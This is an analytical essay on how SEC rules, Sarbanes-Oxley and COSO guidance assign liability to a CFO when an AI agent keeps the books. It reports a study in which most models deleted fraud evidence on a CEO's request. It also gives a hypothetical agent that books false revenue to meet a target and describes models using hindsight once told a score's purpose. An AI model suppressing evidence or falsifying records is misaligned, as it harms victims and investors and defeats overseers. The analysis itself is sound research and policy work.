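An AI system that follows guidance consistently is useful only if the guidance is good. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor employees' messages at a fictional financial firm. He instructed them to protect the firm's profits and obey its chief executive, who asked them to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and of harm to the employee who had discovered it. Rivasseau ran each model ten times in January 2026 and classified the responses himself. The models suppressed evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. Seven models did so every time and four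 never did. One of those four, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

Rivasseau didn't vary the threat of punishment, so his experiment can't measure deterrence. But several models gave the firm's exposure to prosecution as a reason for deleting the messages. Their instructions were to remove messages that could create liability, so this reasoning may only repeat the prompt. It still suggests a risk in fining a company whose AI agent is trying to save it money. A larger fine makes fraud more expensive, but it also increases the incentive to hide the evidence once the fraud has happened.

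The four models that never suppressed evidence received the same instructions as the others and faced no greater threat. The difference must therefore come from how their developers built and trained them.

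## Who answers when an AI system prepares the accounts

Personal liability can't deter an AI agent, but the CEO and CFO still sign the certificates when an agent has kept the books. On 3 December 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on the use of "super intelligence", the SEC's current term for AI, in financial reporting. Its title ends "The Guiding Principles Still Hold" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). According to a Turkish news report, Sabah's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), Hohl's office wrote that management has final responsibility for the financial statements and can't hand it to a technology supplier. The office found that companies use AI mostly for accounting research and reviewing documents, but some have begun to use it in closing the books.

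When an AI agent gets the accounts wrong, an officer's liability depends mainly on what the officer knew.

### A false entry that nobody ordered

Suppose a company pays its CFO a $600,000 bonus if annual profit reaches $200 million. In late December profit stands at $192 million. The CFO has given an AI agent permission to post entries in the ledger, and instructs it to close the books and meet the target. The agent records $40 million of sales for goods that won't leave the warehouse until next quarter. The goods cost $30 million, so profit rises by $10 million to $202 million. The CFO signs both certificates and collects the bonus. A year later the company discovers the error and restates its accounts.

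In one version of the case, the CFO had read the warehouse report and knew that the goods were still there. In another, the warehouse manager warned him by email, and he signed without asking anyone. In the third, he had no sign that anything was wrong. No court appears to have decided a case like this, so the outcomes in the table are predictions from the existing rules.

| Rule | The CFO knew | The CFO ignored the warning | The CFO had no sign of it |
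|---|---|---|---|
| Section 906 | Crime, with up to 10 or 20 years in prison | Crime only if he deliberately avoided the facts | No crime |
| Rule 10b-5 | Fraud | Probably fraud, through recklessness | No fraud by the CFO |
| Rule 13a-14 | Violation | Probable violation | Depends on how he evaluated the controls |
| The company's duty to keep accurate books and adequate controls | Violation, which the SEC can charge him with causing | The same | Possible violation; he is at risk if he was careless about the controls |
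| Rule 10D-1 | Repays $600,000 | Repays $600,000 | Repays $600,000 |

If the CFO knew an entry was false, it makes little difference to his guilt that an AI agent made it, because the false certificate is his own statement. But using an agent could make a large difference to the evidence. David Pruitt needed a subordinate to create his invoices, and at HealthSouth five former CFOs testified against Richard Scrushy. An agent can't refuse out of fear for its career, plead guilty or testify, though it can leave a better record than a person would. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a private body funded by five accounting and finance associations, recommends keeping the prompts, the outputs and the version of the model. Such a log would show what the CFO asked for. If the company keeps no log, prosecutors might have no document or witness to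 rely on.

In the second version, much depends on how specific the warning was. An email about these particular goods makes the danger obvious, which is what most courts require for recklessness. A general warning is much weaker evidence. COSO's guidance warns that generative AI can be "confidently wrong", and if that were enough, any officer who used the technology would be reckless whenever it failed. A harder case falls between the two. Suppose the agent had prematurely booked $2 million in the third quarter, and the CFO corrected the entry but left the agent's permissions unchanged. That inaction looks at least negligent, and a court might call it reckless.

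The third version exposes a gap in fraud law. If a human controller had moved the sales to please his boss, the SEC could sue him, and investors could try to attribute his intent to the company. The agent has no state of mind that the law recognises. Unless somebody set it up to cheat, nobody has scienter, and the claim under Rule 10b-5 may fail against the company as well as the CFO. Investors who overpaid would then have no remedy under that rule, even though the accounts are just as false as in the first version. Their lawyers would probably argue that the instruction to meet the target shows what the CFO wanted, but companies routinely give human staff profit targets, and a target alone doesn't prove an intent to deceive.

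Other rules still apply to a CFO who did not know the figures were wrong. The SEC could use the negligence provisions of section 17(a) if the company or its executives sold securities on the basis of those figures. As far as he knew, the figures he certified were accurate, but he also vouched for the controls. If an agent could post $40 million of revenue without anyone checking that the goods had shipped, he will struggle to explain why he found them effective. The threat is weaker in practice because the SEC has never brought a case over a negligent certificate alone, according to Steinberg and Steinberg on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

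Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may not apply, because it requires misconduct and an AI agent's unprompted error resembles an honest mistake. The SEC would have to find misconduct in how people at the company ran the agent.

### What counts as careful supervision

Whether the CFO was negligent depends on what a reasonable officer would have done to supervise the agent, and the SEC has written no rule on that. Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant there, said in June 2026 that the tools vary too much and change too fast for prescriptive guidance. *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* (Ho, 2026) reports questions Dusza wanted companies to ask instead, including whether management knows which of its outside suppliers' systems use AI. Another was how often management reviews the risks, now that employees at every level experiment with tools that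 once only a few specialists could change.

Other SEC officials have been slightly more concrete. One named the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps as a key safeguard, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). EY (2025) reports that the staff reminded auditors that a model's design needs to be documented and that human oversight is important where AI runs a control. Staff statements such as these have "no legal force or effect", as Hohl noted in a December 2025 statement that appears in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025). The SEC could still cite them to show that a careful officer would have known about the danger.

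COSO goes into much more detail, and Dusza named its framework as a useful resource. It advises companies to treat an AI system's outputs as claims that need evidence, and to give each system a named owner with the authority to change it. In one of its examples, an agent that reconciles accounts may post an entry only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy, and everything else goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, so a CFO about to miss a year-end target couldn't lower the threshold alone.

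COSO also distinguishes between two similar-looking kinds of review. If an agent matches entries to documents and a manager approves them after reading only the agent's output, the company is relying on the AI and needs the same standard of evidence as for any other control over its financial reporting. If the manager repeats the match on all the entries or a sample, the company is not relying on the AI. In the invented case, a reviewer who saw only a screen reading "40 orders, all shipped" would have approved the false sales, while one who checked five delivery receipts would probably have stopped them.

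An illustrative case in the guidance shows how such an error can arise without a profit target. A system estimated a company's unbilled expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system did not detect the change and left out that month's expense, which would have overstated profit. Staff caught the error at month-end because the total was not what they expected. They added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had the controller review the system's logic at each close.

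Outside auditors might catch what the company misses, but their rules barely cover AI. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, notes that recent amendments by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) cover technology-assisted analysis in general, not AI specifically. Board members have said that some companies already use generative tools to draft parts of their financial reports, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) describes dozens of letters in which auditors, investors and lawmakers pressed the board to redesign its oversight, with AI among their main concerns.

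### What happens when the model knows the purpose

The CFO told the agent about the profit target, which may have mattered more than he realised. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) tested whether a language model measures something differently when told what the measurement is for. They gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of large U.S. companies' earnings calls and asked it to score each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. A second prompt added only one sentence, which explained that the score would later help predict the company's share return for the month.

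They then calculated the monthly return from buying the highest-scoring fifth of companies and betting against the lowest-scoring fifth. The model's training data ended on 1 October 2023, and the sample ran from January 2022 to December 2024.

| Average return per month | Before the training data ended | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model told the purpose | 1.55% | 2.27% |
| Model not told | 1.07% | 2.24% |

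Telling the model the purpose helped only in months that the training data covered. If it had improved how the model interpreted transcripts, the advantage should have continued after those months. Cao and colleagues conclude that the model used information about later events from its training data. They saw this directly when they had a newer model, GPT-5, score First Republic Bank for April 2023. When they told it the purpose, it mentioned the bank's failure on 1 May in its written reasoning and gave a score of −0.55. Without the purpose, it used only the transcript and gave 0.3. The first score was arguably closer to the truth about the bank, but it no longer measured what the transcript conveyed.

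The effect was hard to remove. When a neutral prompt followed an exchange about whether sentiment predicts share returns, the effect was about as large as when the prompt stated the purpose. Instructing the model to audit its own answer for hindsight cut the effect by about 45 percent.

Cao and colleagues hold people accountable for the bias because people decide which goals and context the model sees. This is a judgement about responsibility, which the experiment could not prove. Their explanation also implies that developers share responsibility, because they train models to be useful for whatever purpose the prompt implies. The results don't apply directly to accounting. An agent closing December's books has no knowledge of next year's events to draw on, and the researchers didn't ask any model to falsify anything.

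Still, the finding is a reason to keep the profit target from an agent that makes accounting estimates, such as how much of what customers owe will never be paid. Cao and colleagues recommend separating measurement from evaluation in this way. That may be difficult in a company where the agent can read budgets and emails that mention the target. But leaving the target out of the prompt is easy, and a CFO who includes it will find it harder to call the result unforeseeable.

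### Whether the officer's liability restores deterrence

In principle, the threat of personal liability can change how a CFO uses an AI agent, even though it can't deter the agent itself. A CFO who expects to answer for the agent's entries has a reason to test it before giving it access to the ledger, limit what it can post, and keep people involved in the tasks where it tends to fail.

Clawbacks alone don't provide that reason. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent will make a false entry that wins the CFO his $600,000 bonus, and a one-in-three chance that someone discovers it. Before tax, the agent's errors bring him $60,000 on average and the clawback takes back $20,000. An honest CFO who doesn't check the agent's work therefore comes out $40,000 ahead. If discovery would also cost him $2 million in penalties and lost pay because he had neglected the controls, he would be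 about $27,000 worse off on average. Most of the deterrence therefore comes from liability for careless supervision, which the SEC seldom enforces on its own. The SEC may also be focused on other AI issues. According to National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026), the enforcement director's main concern about AI is whether companies give investors accurate information about it.

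The threat is also useful only if the CFO can find the error. Kolt's doubts about monitoring AI agents seem too pessimistic when an entry depends on a shipping date, since a reviewer can check whether a lorry left the warehouse without understanding why the agent made the entry. The agent's speed needn't prevent review either. Suppose it posts 100,000 entries at year end. If the false revenue is in one $40 million sale, checking every sale above $1 million will catch it. If the agent spreads it over 4,000 sales of $10,000, a random sample of 50 of the 100,000 entries has an 87 percent chance of including at least one. But both checks fail if the agent also writes the shipping records that the reviewer consults. Estimates are even harder to check, because there may be no outside record to compare them with. In those cases, more liability can't help the CFO find errors, though it might persuade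 him not to use the agent.

Critics can fairly object that holding a CFO liable for an AI system's errors punishes him for signing the accounts rather than for anything he controlled. He didn't build the model, may not know when its supplier updates it, and can't question it as he would a financial controller. If he tested it properly and it failed anyway, other CFOs would learn from his penalty only that the job has become riskier.

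The usual reply is that certification has always covered other people's work. The CFO of a company with 50,000 employees has never seen most of the entries he vouches for, and Congress made him responsible for the system that produces them. He also decides whether an AI agent may post to the ledger at all. This reply answers the complaint about control well, at least while boards leave that decision to him, but it is less convincing about the assurances he gets from subordinates. He has some reason to trust a human controller who signs a form confirming that goods have shipped, because the controller risks his job and perhaps prosecution if he lies, whereas an agent giving a similar assurance faces neither risk.

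COSO's named owner could fill part of that gap. The CFO could ask the owner to confirm in writing each quarter what the agent may post, how staff tested it and which errors they found. The owner has a career to lose and can refuse to sign. But unlike the controller, the owner can vouch only for the testing, and may know no more than the CFO about any particular sale.
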